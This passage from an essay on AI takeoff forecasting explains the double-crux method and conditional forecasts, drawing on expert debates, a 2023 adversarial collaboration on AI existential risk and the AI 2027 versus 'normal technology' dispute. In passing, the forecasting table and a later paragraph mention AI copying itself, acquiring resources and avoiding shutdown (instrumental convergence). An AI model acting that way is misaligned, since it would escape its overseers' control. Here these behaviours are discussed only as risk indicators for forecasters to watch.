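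But the same developer thought cruxes were more common than Lewis claimed, because many separate reasons can depend on one assumption. You might believe that objects fall with an acceleration of about 9.8 metres per second squared because of a textbook, an experiment at school and trust in physicists. If you then learned that you were on the moon, these reasons would no longer matter, even though none of them was wrong. Similarly, Davidson can accept most of Reed's evidence that AI is good only at what it has practised, but still think the evidence matters little because it concerns trained models and not learning algorithms.

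There is little evidence that double crux works. CFAR's account cites several hundred people who learned it at workshops. Lewis replied that these people had chosen to attend, had often spent thousands on fees and travel, and had enjoyed the workshops for reasons unrelated to double crux. Their satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the technique works, as it is for alternative medicine.

The closest thing to an experiment on double crux was at a workshop where instructors taught the method to half the participants and general principles of good discussion to the other half. The double crux group did noticeably better at resolving disagreements afterwards. However, only that group had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions, so that step alone might explain the difference. The comparison was also informal, and the people running it had helped to develop the method.

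Lewis is probably right about overall forecasts, such as the year AI will surpass people at everything, because these combine many judgements. Double crux is more likely to work when both sides have written out their arguments as a few steps, as Davidson and Reed have. Even in their case, the reconstruction produced two linked statements and an asymmetry, much as Lewis would expect.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

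Real conversations about AI are messier. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) begins with Yudkowsky responding live to Christiano's essay arguing for a gradual takeoff. Christiano had already made the disagreement concrete by predicting that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

Yudkowsky was happy to argue against this, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within a few days counted as the economy doubling. But the test is of little use in practice. Christiano had described a fast takeoff as growth jumping from 3% a year to 3,000%, and Yudkowsky replied that he expected growth of about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. The two views predict similar growth for a long time, and if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be alive afterwards to check the statistics.

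Christiano and Yudkowsky did find the step they disagreed on. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse one would already transform the world. Yudkowsky accepted the first claim in some sense but denied that the second followed from it. He pointed out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but nowhere near 10% of our effect on the environment. In double crux terms, they disagreed about whether the first claim implied the second, so more evidence for the first would not have helped resolve the disagreement.

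The discussion continued with more participants in a transcript by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. Christiano said that new technology generally takes a lot of work before it becomes valuable. Yudkowsky agreed that it often does, but said this premise alone didn't separate their views enough. He listed others that might, such as whether several companies would each invest $10 billion before anyone needed to spend $100 billion, and whether the smaller sum would already buy large benefits. These were better candidates for cruxes because people could observe them.

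Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, came closest to naming a crux. Shah argued from history that if about one technology in twenty had brought a sudden jump in impact, then the chance that AI would do so was about 5%, unless something about AI justified a higher number. One possible justification was the claim that general intelligence is a different kind of thing from what neural networks do, and Shah called something of this sort "quite crux-y". Shah then asked Rob Bensinger, who leaned towards Yudkowsky's view, whether learning that there was no such difference would change Bensinger's mind, and guessed that it wouldn't.

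Bensinger's answer revealed a different disagreement, about which evidence counts. Facts about computer science or human thought could have persuaded him that AI would improve gradually. But he gave almost no weight to the history of steam engines and telescopes, because the workings of a brain don't depend on how other inventions turned out. A better survey of past technologies would therefore have shifted only Shah's view.

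They spent much of several days on an analogy instead. Bensinger asked what someone in 1800 should have thought if an alien had told them that new physics would one day produce bombs able to destroy cities. Should they have expected the bombs to ignite the atmosphere as well? Partway through, Shah admitted losing track of what the analogy was supposed to show about AI. Nate Soares, who also took part, later observed that Yudkowsky's side and the gradualists each had trouble using the other's model, which seemed to make bad predictions when they applied it to new cases.

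The conversations therefore usefully found where the two arguments diverge, but they mostly did not find near-term observations that would show who was right. Yudkowsky also complained of a common mistake that makes such observations harder to find. When he sketched one possible scenario to show that an argument was invalid, people thought his whole view depended on that scenario and that any flaw in it refuted him.

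### Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil in 2023

The three forecasters in *AI Timelines* had median forecasts of 4, 13 and 40 years until remote work is automated. They wrote back and forth for about three hours. Oliver Habryka moderated and began by asking each forecaster which of their beliefs the other two would most disagree with.

Cotra and Kokotajlo turned out to have no single crux. They discussed how well AI learns from a few examples, how badly unusual inputs confuse it, and how long it takes to turn a promising system into a useful one. On each point, both thought the problem was real but solvable, but Kokotajlo expected solving it to take less time than Cotra did. Kokotajlo said they seemed to "agree qualitatively but disagree quantitatively", and Cotra thought this was basically right.

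Cotra gave a scenario like Kokotajlo's a probability of about 25%, and Kokotajlo gave it about 50%. Cotra said a gap of this size is hard to argue about because it amounts to one bit of evidence, which could come from almost anywhere. (Measured in odds, the gap is a factor of three, or about 1.6 bits.) This is the kind of disagreement Lewis described.

Habryka suggested that the crux between Cotra and Kokotajlo might be whether AI would arrive before progress slowed. AI companies could still expand quickly by spending more on existing chips, but within a few years they would need new factories, and progress would slow. Cotra and Kokotajlo did disagree about this, but that was nearly the same as disagreeing about when AI would arrive. One of them answered that the reasons for this disagreement were the ones they were already discussing.

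Erdil had a clearer crux, which was whether Davidson's model missed something important. The model forecasts AI progress from the amount of computing power available, and Cotra and Kokotajlo both relied on models of this kind, including Davidson's. Erdil gave a 50% chance that, looking back in 30 years, he would think Davidson's model had captured all or most of what mattered. If he had been sure of that, he would have more or less agreed with Cotra. But he worried that the model might be missing something nobody had thought of, which is hard to investigate directly.

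The most promising crux was transfer, meaning how well an AI can use what it learned in one field to learn another. Erdil said he would move substantially towards shorter timelines if, by 2025, he saw an AI trained on platform and adventure games become decent at its first shooting game after about an hour. Habryka assumed that Cotra expected such transfer within a decade, and was very surprised that she leaned towards thinking it wouldn't happen. Seeing it would have shortened her forecast as well. Kokotajlo did not consider transfer a crux.

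So transfer was a crux for both Cotra and Erdil, but not a double crux, because neither expected it soon. They disagreed about what would happen without it. Cotra thought companies could train AI directly to do AI research, so that it would be good at research the way grizzly bears are good at catching salmon, but still poor at learning anything very different. Erdil said he didn't expect a system to be able to automate AI research without also being able to take over the other work of running an AI company.

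A better crux for the two of them would have been whether AI can automate AI research while still learning badly in unfamiliar fields. They disagreed about it, it mattered to both forecasts, and they could have watched for the answer. They only reached it near the end, when they were short of time, and didn't develop it. Davidson's argument about data depends on the same claim, because it assumes AI that matches people at research but needs far more data to learn something new.

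One crux came up because of an ambiguous phrase. Kokotajlo had written a short scenario in which an AI was "basically doing all the work by itself", and Erdil said that at this stage he would be 95% sure that artificial general intelligence was close or already there. Cotra was surprised, because she had taken the phrase to mean that the AI did the technical research while people still managed it. Erdil had taken it to mean that the AI ran the whole company. He said that learning an AI could do what Cotra described might hardly change his forecast.

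The cruxes people name aren't always what later changes their minds. In a comment on the dialogue just over a year later, Cotra wrote that her timelines had become substantially shorter, mainly because AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks lasting a few hours. She had thought AI would take two to three years to master a new set of tests, and it now looked like one to one and a half. She could have named this rate of progress as a crux in 2023, when she was funding the development of such tests, but the conversation had concentrated on transfer.

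Erdil had also described his median scenario in enough detail for others to check. He thought individual AI companies might earn around $30 billion a year in ten years, and AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five. A reviewer, writing after 2024 had ended, expected the first in about three years and the second in about two. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts how the forecasts of all three, and of other researchers, changed between 2023 and April 2026. Anyone who names a crux now could later use a record like this to check whether that crux was what changed their forecast.

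### Signs of a false crux

A false crux is a statement that seems as if it should settle a disagreement but wouldn't. These are some ways to recognise one during a conversation:

| Sign | Remedy |
| --- | --- |
| Someone concedes the point at once, and their forecast stays the same. | Ask what else they expect to happen that makes the point unimportant. |
| Both people accept the statement but draw different conclusions from it. | Write down the missing premise and discuss that. |
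| The statement is the main question in other words. | Ask what would cause it to be true or false. |
| A small change of wording produces a large change in someone's answer. | Agree on the wording in writing, and say what each person would observe. |
| The conversation has moved to an analogy or a single scenario. | Drop it, and see whether anyone's forecast changes. |
| Only one person would change their mind. | Treat it as that person's crux, and ask the other for theirs. |
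| Nobody can think of evidence that would bear on it in the next few years. | Look for a narrower claim that follows from it, or discuss something else. |

The first sign can be confusing. One of the method's teachers described a person who accepted every argument about the damage climate change would do, but still saw little point in cutting emissions. This person thought the damage would be so bad that only deliberately engineering the climate could help. More evidence of damage would have strengthened the view it was supposed to refute. Similarly, evidence that AI is spreading through the economy faster than expected might not count against Reed's argument that AI gets better by being used.

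Lewis also suggested a check using two numbers. If someone would give up the main claim if they learned the crux was false, they can't consistently be more confident of the main claim than of the crux. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to AI learning most jobs within two years, but only 50% to companies gathering the data within months. Even if the forecaster were certain of the main claim whenever companies succeeded, that would account for only 50 of the 70 percentage points. At least 20 must come from cases where companies fail, so the forecaster must give the main claim at least a 40% chance in those cases (20 out of 50). Slow data collection would lower this forecast but wouldn't overturn it. The forecaster must have some other route in mind, such as simulation or learning on the job, and the conversation should turn to that route.

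## Finding cruxes through conditional forecasts

Lewis's check compares a person's confidence in the main claim with their confidence in the crux. If each person also gives two conditional forecasts, we can calculate how much a question matters to each of them and how much closer together the answer would bring their forecasts. The conditional forecasts are the probability a person would give the main outcome if they learned that the crux was true, and the probability if they learned that it was false.

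### Checking that the numbers fit together

Call the main outcome U and the candidate crux C, and write P(U|C) for the probability of U if C is true. The four numbers have to satisfy this rule:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

Someone's forecast today should be the average of the two forecasts they might hold after learning whether C is true, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose they would go up to 80% if C were true and down to 40% if it were false, and they give C a 50% chance. They should be at 60% now. If they say 70%, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, and they have to decide which.

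The rule also limits how far a crux can move a forecast. Someone who gives rapid takeoff a 10% chance and the crux a 40% chance can't say the crux would raise their forecast above 25%, because 40% of anything higher is more than 10%.

It also means that forecasters contradict themselves if they expect to become more confident on average. A participant in a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute guessed there was about a 50% chance of revising one forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. The participant then realised that this made the current forecast too low, and multiplied it by ten.

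The Institute asked its participants for only three of the numbers and calculated P(U|not C) from the rule. This saves effort, but any mistake in those three numbers affects the calculated one. If C has an 80% chance, overstating P(U|C) by 5 points lowers the calculated P(U|not C) by 20 points.

### An invented example

Suppose A gives rapid takeoff a 60% chance and B gives it 10%. They consider two questions they could answer at the end of 2028. The job question is whether an AI has learned an unfamiliar office job from a month of recordings and does it as well as a typical employee. The automation question is whether AI leads at least 90% of research and development at a major AI company.

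| | A | B | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rapid takeoff, today | 60% | 10% | 50 |
| Chance of yes on the job question | 50% | 10% | |
| Rapid takeoff if yes | 90% | 55% | 35 |
| Rapid takeoff if no | 30% | 5% | 25 |
| Chance of yes on the automation question | 50% | 40% | |
| Rapid takeoff if yes | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| Rapid takeoff if no | 30% | 10% | 20 |

The numbers are consistent. On the job question, for example, the weighted average of B's two conditional forecasts is 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%.

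A and B disagree about how likely a yes is, so the simplest approach is to average their probabilities and use the result to weight the two possible gaps. For the job question the average is 30%, and the expected gap is 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 25 = 28 points, so the expected gap reduction is 22 points. For the automation question the average is 45%, and the expected gap is 0.45 × 80 + 0.55 × 20 = 47 points, a reduction of only 3. The automation question matters as much to A as the job question does, but it is not a crux for B, and a yes would leave A and B further apart than they are now.

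A and B would each expect the other's forecast to change more than their own. A thinks yes and no are equally likely on the job question, so A expects B to end up at 30% on average, leaving a gap of 30 points. B thinks a yes is unlikely and expects A to come down to 36% on average, leaving a gap of 26 points.

If two forecasters agree on how likely it is that the answer to a question will be yes, each expects the other's forecast to stay the same on average, so the expected gap between their forecasts cannot shrink. A double crux therefore has to be a question they disagree about.

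### The Institute's measures

The Institute uses two measures that do a similar job. Value of information is how much one person expects to learn about the main outcome from the answer to a question. Value of discrimination is how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, build both from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

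KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. KL(p, q) is how much better a forecaster should expect to score by using p instead of q, if p is right. The value of information is the average of this improvement over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

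For two people with forecasts a and b, the Institute measures disagreement in both directions and adds the results:

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

The value of discrimination is the disagreement today minus the expected disagreement once the answer is known:

VOD = D(today) − [P(C) × D(if C) + P(not C) × D(if not C)]

Here P(C) comes from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. On the job question, A's odds are 1 to 1 and B's are 1 to 9, so the combined odds are 1 to 3, or 25%. The two people should expect to agree more if the VOD is positive and less if it is negative.

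Raw VOI values are hard to interpret, so the Institute also gives them as percentages of what the person would gain from learning the main outcome itself. The following table applies both approaches to the invented example.

| | Job question | Automation question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected gap (50 points today) | 28 points | 47 points |
| Expected disagreement on the Institute's measure | 56% lower | 33% higher |
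| Value of information for A, as a share of the maximum | 30% | 30% |
| Value of information for B, as a share of the maximum | 24% | 0% |

The two approaches lead to opposite conclusions about whether the automation question would bring A and B closer together. In percentage points, the gap between 90% and 10% is 1.6 times as large as the gap between 60% and 10%. On the Institute's measure it is 2.7 times as large, because logarithms heavily penalise a confident forecast that turns out wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because many of their participants gave very low probabilities, and they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. For forecasts between about 10% and 90%, percentage points are easier to understand. Both are worth calculating, and a question that does well on only one is probably a weak double crux.

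### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The Institute tried the method in April and May 2023 in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover for at least a million years. The study did not cover how fast AI would improve after automating its own research, so its numbers are not evidence about takeoff, but we can still learn about the method from it.

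Eleven participants were sceptical of the risk and eleven were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes.

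Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the staff turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. All but one would resolve by about 2030. The table shows some of them, with each group's median forecasts. (Each median can come from a different person, so the rows don't have to satisfy the consistency rule.)

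| What might happen by 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned, sceptics | Concerned group's risk forecast: if yes, if no | Sceptics' risk forecast: if yes, if no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1%, 0.1% |
| The computing needed for a top result in a major area of AI falls 100-fold within a month. | 15%, 2% | 32%, 23% | 0.3%, 0.1% |
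| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates of the risk. | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more. | 30%, 5% | 28%, 17% | 1%, 0.02% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics. | 10%, 20% | 20%, 24% | 0.12%, 0.1% |
| The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year. | 25%, 10% | 25%, 25% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

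The METR question would reduce disagreement the most. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. But for a typical pair, it would remove only about 5% of the disagreement.

That pair was a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom the report calls Blake and Yael. Blake started at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities by the end of 2030, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so they would disagree more. If it didn't, Yael would come down to 19.4%. Their combined probability that it would was 22%, so the expected gap was about 21.7 points, down from 22.7. Nearly all the agreement the question could produce would come from Yael worrying less after several years without such a finding.

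The question about the five safety researchers would instead increase disagreement by about 10% for the typical pair. It was highly informative for the concerned group, but the median sceptic would ignore the answer. The most likely answer was no, which would make the concerned participant slightly more worried. Each group's most informative question to resolve by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Participants probably meant that such a change would be a sign of important new evidence, not that they would copy those people.

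Faster economic growth by 2030 had no value as a crux for the median member of either group. Growth of at least 15% in a single year by 2070 mattered a great deal to the concerned group, but participants disagreed about its implications. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, while eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely because such growth might show that people could control powerful AI. The other four would not have changed their forecasts. Anyone who uses economic growth as a crux about takeoff should first ask each side which way it would move their forecasts.

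Even for each participant's own best question, the median value was only 5% of the maximum in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics. The job question in the invented example is far better than any question these 22 people found in two months.

### How little the forecasts moved

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Much of the fall had little to do with the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of these gave the reason that governments and the public had reacted more seriously to AI than they expected, or that regulation now seemed likelier to help. (OpenAI had just released GPT-4.)

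Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of movement. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as that group did itself. Adversarial collaborations in other fields also tend to end without a clear winner. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

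The groups were much closer on longer-run questions. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people's lives very bad within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

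So the sceptics expected very capable AI this century and then a delay of centuries. In follow-up interviews, they said that many important tasks might still need people, that physical skills would lag behind mental ones, and that AI might run out of useful training data. Two said they would revise their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data as people do. This resembles Reed's position, but we can't tell from a few interviews how common it is among sceptics about takeoff.

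### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The 2023 project followed the Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of June to October 2022, in which superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other about threats to humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%. Neither group persuaded the other much. But they often agreed about AI in the near term, which helps explain why near-term cruxes were hard to find. If two people give an event the same probability, learning whether it happens can't be expected to bring their views closer.

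Both groups underestimated near-term progress. Superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. According to The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to the test results AI later achieved. These forecasts all erred in the same direction, though the errors are not independent, because one period of fast general progress can raise scores on many tests at once.

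This matters for the 2023 study because a crux's value of information depends on how likely someone thinks the event in question is. The median sceptic gave the METR question a 1% chance, so it had a very low value even though a yes would have raised the sceptic's risk forecast tenfold. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeated the calculation using the concerned group's probabilities, the question's median value for the sceptics rose more than a hundredfold, and it moved from eighth to second in their ranking. If sceptics underestimate how soon new AI abilities will arrive, their cruxes may be better than the standard calculation suggests.

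A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study argued that an argument that fails to persuade people chosen for their good predictions is probably not a good one. The tournament results weaken this point for arguments about AI abilities. They don't show that the superforecasters were wrong about extinction, because someone can underestimate AI's progress and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

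AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, as Patel notes, so one of the 37 questions has now resolved yes. The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the other group 10%, and neither group had expected it to change their risk forecast much. The Institute could easily test whether conditional forecasts are informative by asking the same 22 people for new forecasts and checking whether these changed as little as they had predicted.

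Newer panels cover a wider range of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *About FRI* that it asks experts and skilled forecasters about AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk, and also asks for conditional forecasts about policies. Conditional forecasts need careful interpretation because they are not predictions of what a policy would cause. For example, a participant in the 2023 study who thought US regulation of AI would help might still have become more worried on learning that it had been enacted, because governments are more likely to act once AI looks dangerous.

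### Where the method fails

**The answer can come too late to be useful.** Most of the 2023 questions resolve by 2030, but the main question resolves in 2100, which limits how much forecasters can learn from the early answers. This should be less of a problem for takeoff, because rapid takeoff would follow within a few years of the developments that make it possible. But if the clearest sign that Davidson is right is that AI has learned most jobs, there will be nothing left to forecast by the time that question resolves. A partial remedy is reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends. It rewards top forecasters for predicting each other's judgments, so they can be scored before the outcome is known. This gives them a reason to think carefully now, but it can't correct a mistake they all share.

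Very small probabilities cause other problems. To be consistent, someone whose forecast is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to learning something that would raise it above 1%, so almost every question will look uninformative to them. People also have little feel for such numbers. The participant who multiplied a forecast by ten later did so again, with "very little in the way of logic" by their own account. Another discovered that a typing error had made their first forecast ten times too low. A tenfold change in such a small probability hardly changes a gap measured in percentage points, but it can noticeably change the Institute's measure.

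A question can also have a low expected value simply because a yes is unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore separately list "red flags", events that would worry someone a lot if they happened. The sceptics gave only a 0.25% chance that AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030, but such disasters would have raised their median risk forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%. Two people discussing takeoff should list such events too, since they may be wrong about how unlikely the events are.

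Conditional forecasts seem to be fragile even when the probabilities are larger. When the concerned group spent about ten minutes on the question about escalating disasters, their median forecast of the main outcome was 37% if the answer was yes, well above their forecast if it was no. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the effect reversed, and their forecast if the answer was yes was 17%, below their forecast if it was no. The study's published data, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, also contain different forecasts of the main outcome from the same person on different questions. Anyone using the method should ask forecasters for important numbers twice, some days apart, and ignore differences between cruxes that are smaller than the changes between the two sets of answers.

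**The participants may not represent their side.** The Institute chose sceptics who had given extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament and had explained themselves well. It found the concerned participants partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Choosing people who disagree strongly is reasonable for a study of disagreement, but it leaves out everyone in the middle, and eleven people is a small group. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their participants, they found that the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise. Members of the same group also disagreed about whether a given event should raise or lower their forecasts. Calculating the expected gap for each pair of people is therefore safer than comparing the averages of two camps.

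**People may choose a crux because it is easy to resolve.** Both groups in 2023 cared about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being shut down. One question meant to make this measurable was whether at least four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate it in different areas. Knowing the answer would have been of no value to the median participant in either group. One participant thought the demonstration would be too easy, and another said the answer depended entirely on who was judging.

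The same could easily happen with takeoff. Davidson and Reed might settle on the question of whether businesses have started selling recordings of their staff at work, because nobody could argue about the answer, and then find that it changed neither forecast. To avoid this, they could first write down their conditional forecasts for the vague question they care about, then do the same for the precise one. If the precise question changes their forecasts much less, it leaves out whatever made the vague one important.

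Talking to people who know the subject seems to produce good questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked AI experts which events would change their view of the risk, and arranged the answers as branching sets of forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This comparison uses forecasts from only eight superforecasters, and a question nine times as informative as a very weak one may still not be very informative. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast the four most informative questions alongside the main one.

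Considering questions one at a time can also hide a crux that has two parts. Suppose B would expect rapid takeoff only if both AI could learn from recordings and businesses allowed the recording. B gives each condition a 30% chance, treats them as independent, and gives rapid takeoff a 70% chance if both are true and 4% otherwise. B's overall forecast is then about 10%. Finding out that AI can learn from recordings would raise it to only about 24%, but finding out that both conditions are true would raise it to 70%. The 2023 study didn't ask for forecasts conditional on several answers at once, so it may have missed combinations like this. Davidson's forecast probably depends on such a combination, so the method should include at least one question about both parts together.

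The hardest problem is that two people may think about the question in different terms. *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues, in discussing the 2023 study, that this is often why people disagree, and that a shared list of questions may suit neither of them. The essay suggests putting your own probabilities into the other person's breakdown of the problem. Reed could estimate how long each of Davidson's three phases should take, and Davidson could do the same with Reed's five steps. If either of them couldn't put a number on a phase or step, or thought it made no sense, they would have found a disagreement that no list of forecasting questions would have shown them.

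## When the two sides name different cruxes

Davidson and Reed at least argue about the same step, which is how AI gets from doing research to doing other jobs. People with different views of how technology changes the world often can't agree on which step to argue about, because each side names a crux that the other thinks is unimportant.

The best-documented case began in April 2025, when two pieces came out within two weeks of each other. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet and its main effects to take decades. The two pieces soon came to stand for the two sides of the debate. The journalist Ezra Klein has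 used them this way, according to Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*.

### The two causal pictures

The *AI 2027* team thinks the decisive steps will happen inside AI companies. AI takes over coding and then the rest of AI research, which produces better AI researchers, which speed up the research again. The team expects very steep growth without a sudden jump. Once a company has superintelligence, it can use it to remove the remaining obstacles. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the team's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Alexander gives the example of influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. On this view, slow adoption by most businesses hardly matters. The team cares mainly about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces.

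Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start to use the products, and eventually whole industries reorganise around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the early stages depend on lessons from the later ones. Self-driving cars improved through a loop of practice and correction much like AlphaZero's, but it took more than two decades instead of hours, because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the last. AI may have to go through such a loop separately in each industry, or even in each firm, because much of what organisations know is unwritten. The benefits of electricity also took time to show up in productivity statistics, nearly 40 years from Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to work out a new way to lay out a factory.

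Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to strong AGI, meaning AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as top humans at virtually everything. They consider strong AGI a joint property of a system and its environment, so they don't think a company could build it in a laboratory. Building it would require a feedback loop with the real world, and that loop would determine how fast it could be built.

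Alexander replies that the speed limit on learning to drive can't be very low, because teenagers learn in a few months. He thinks the argument about decade-long loops assumes that AI will never learn from less data than it needs now, or at least never from less than people need. His reply is about how many rounds of experience AI needs, while most of Narayanan and Kapoor's limits are about how long each round takes. Safety rules and the social harm experiments can cause slow a round down no matter how much AI learns from it.

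Both could be right. If each round of real-world use takes two years, an AI that needs ten rounds takes 20 years, and one that needs a single round takes two. So Alexander's point would matter a lot even if all of Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits were real. Their best answer is that there may be no single algorithm that learns efficiently in every setting. They note that language models can already learn from a few examples, but only for a limited set of tasks.

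### A crux for one side only

Alexander calls AI improving itself the key point of disagreement, and is surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a side issue. They explained why in a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They think the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. They also wrote that Alexander's reply mostly talked past them, because his cruxes were not theirs. They didn't answer it point by point because they expected to talk past him in turn. They preferred moderated conversations, which they had held eight to ten times in the past year.

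If an AI company proved next year that AI did all its research and had made progress much faster, Alexander would become far more confident of his forecast, while Narayanan and Kapoor would want to know what had changed in hospitals and law firms. If researchers instead showed that AI self-improvement always stalls, Alexander would have to give up most of his forecast, but Narayanan and Kapoor would keep theirs. They were consistent about this when interest in their essay rose after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5, telling their new supporters that neither a weak product nor a breakthrough the next day was a reason to change their minds about the essay.

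However, self-improving AI should still change their forecast by some amount. In a note to the guide, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, describes their framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one that self-improvement might cause. But he adds that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. A pair of conditional forecasts, one with self-improvement and one without, would show how much it changes their forecast, but they haven't published any.

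Narayanan and Kapoor might decline to give detailed forecasts, because the two sides also disagree about what forecasts are good for. The *AI 2027* team often asks them what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much like 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045, and considers it a weakness that they have no detailed scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios only make sense within the other side's worldview, because they expect that human and political choices could lead to very different futures. Alexander had to guess their timeline. He estimated 50 to 100 years because they had compared the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when nobody could have predicted electricity.

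The two sides even disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and concludes that AI is spreading extremely fast. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but that included using it to transcribe notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Alexander is mostly counting people who have started to use AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want to know how much they use it, what for, and whether their organisations have changed. Counting users can overstate AI's effect, because millions of people can try a product without changing how they work. But brief use can still have a large effect. As Alexander points out, an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session.

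### What "human ability" means

The argument about the limits of forecasting and persuasion is a more detailed example of how this kind of misunderstanding happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think people already perform about as well as possible at many tasks, because most of the remaining error is irreducible, meaning it comes from chance. They therefore predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple software tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

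Alexander agrees that there is a limit but sees no reason why it should be at the human level. He doubts that there is a single human level, because the best person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the best person in a city of a million. He argues that in 1980 Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then found superforecasters who did better, and teams with good software later did better than individual superforecasters. Alexander adds that human brains evolved on the savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasting ability.

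Narayanan and Kapoor were baffled by the point about the savanna. Just before making their predictions, they had argued that human ability doesn't depend mainly on biology. Modern people have almost the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because of better knowledge and tools. By "human ability", Narayanan and Kapoor mean what trained people can do with the tools of their time, including AI. Their view therefore includes the improvement since 1980 that Alexander presented as a refutation.

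It helps to separate three quantities:

- **T** is how well the best human team forecasts with the tools of its time.
- **A** is how well AI forecasts alone.
- **L** is the best anyone could do with the information available at the time.

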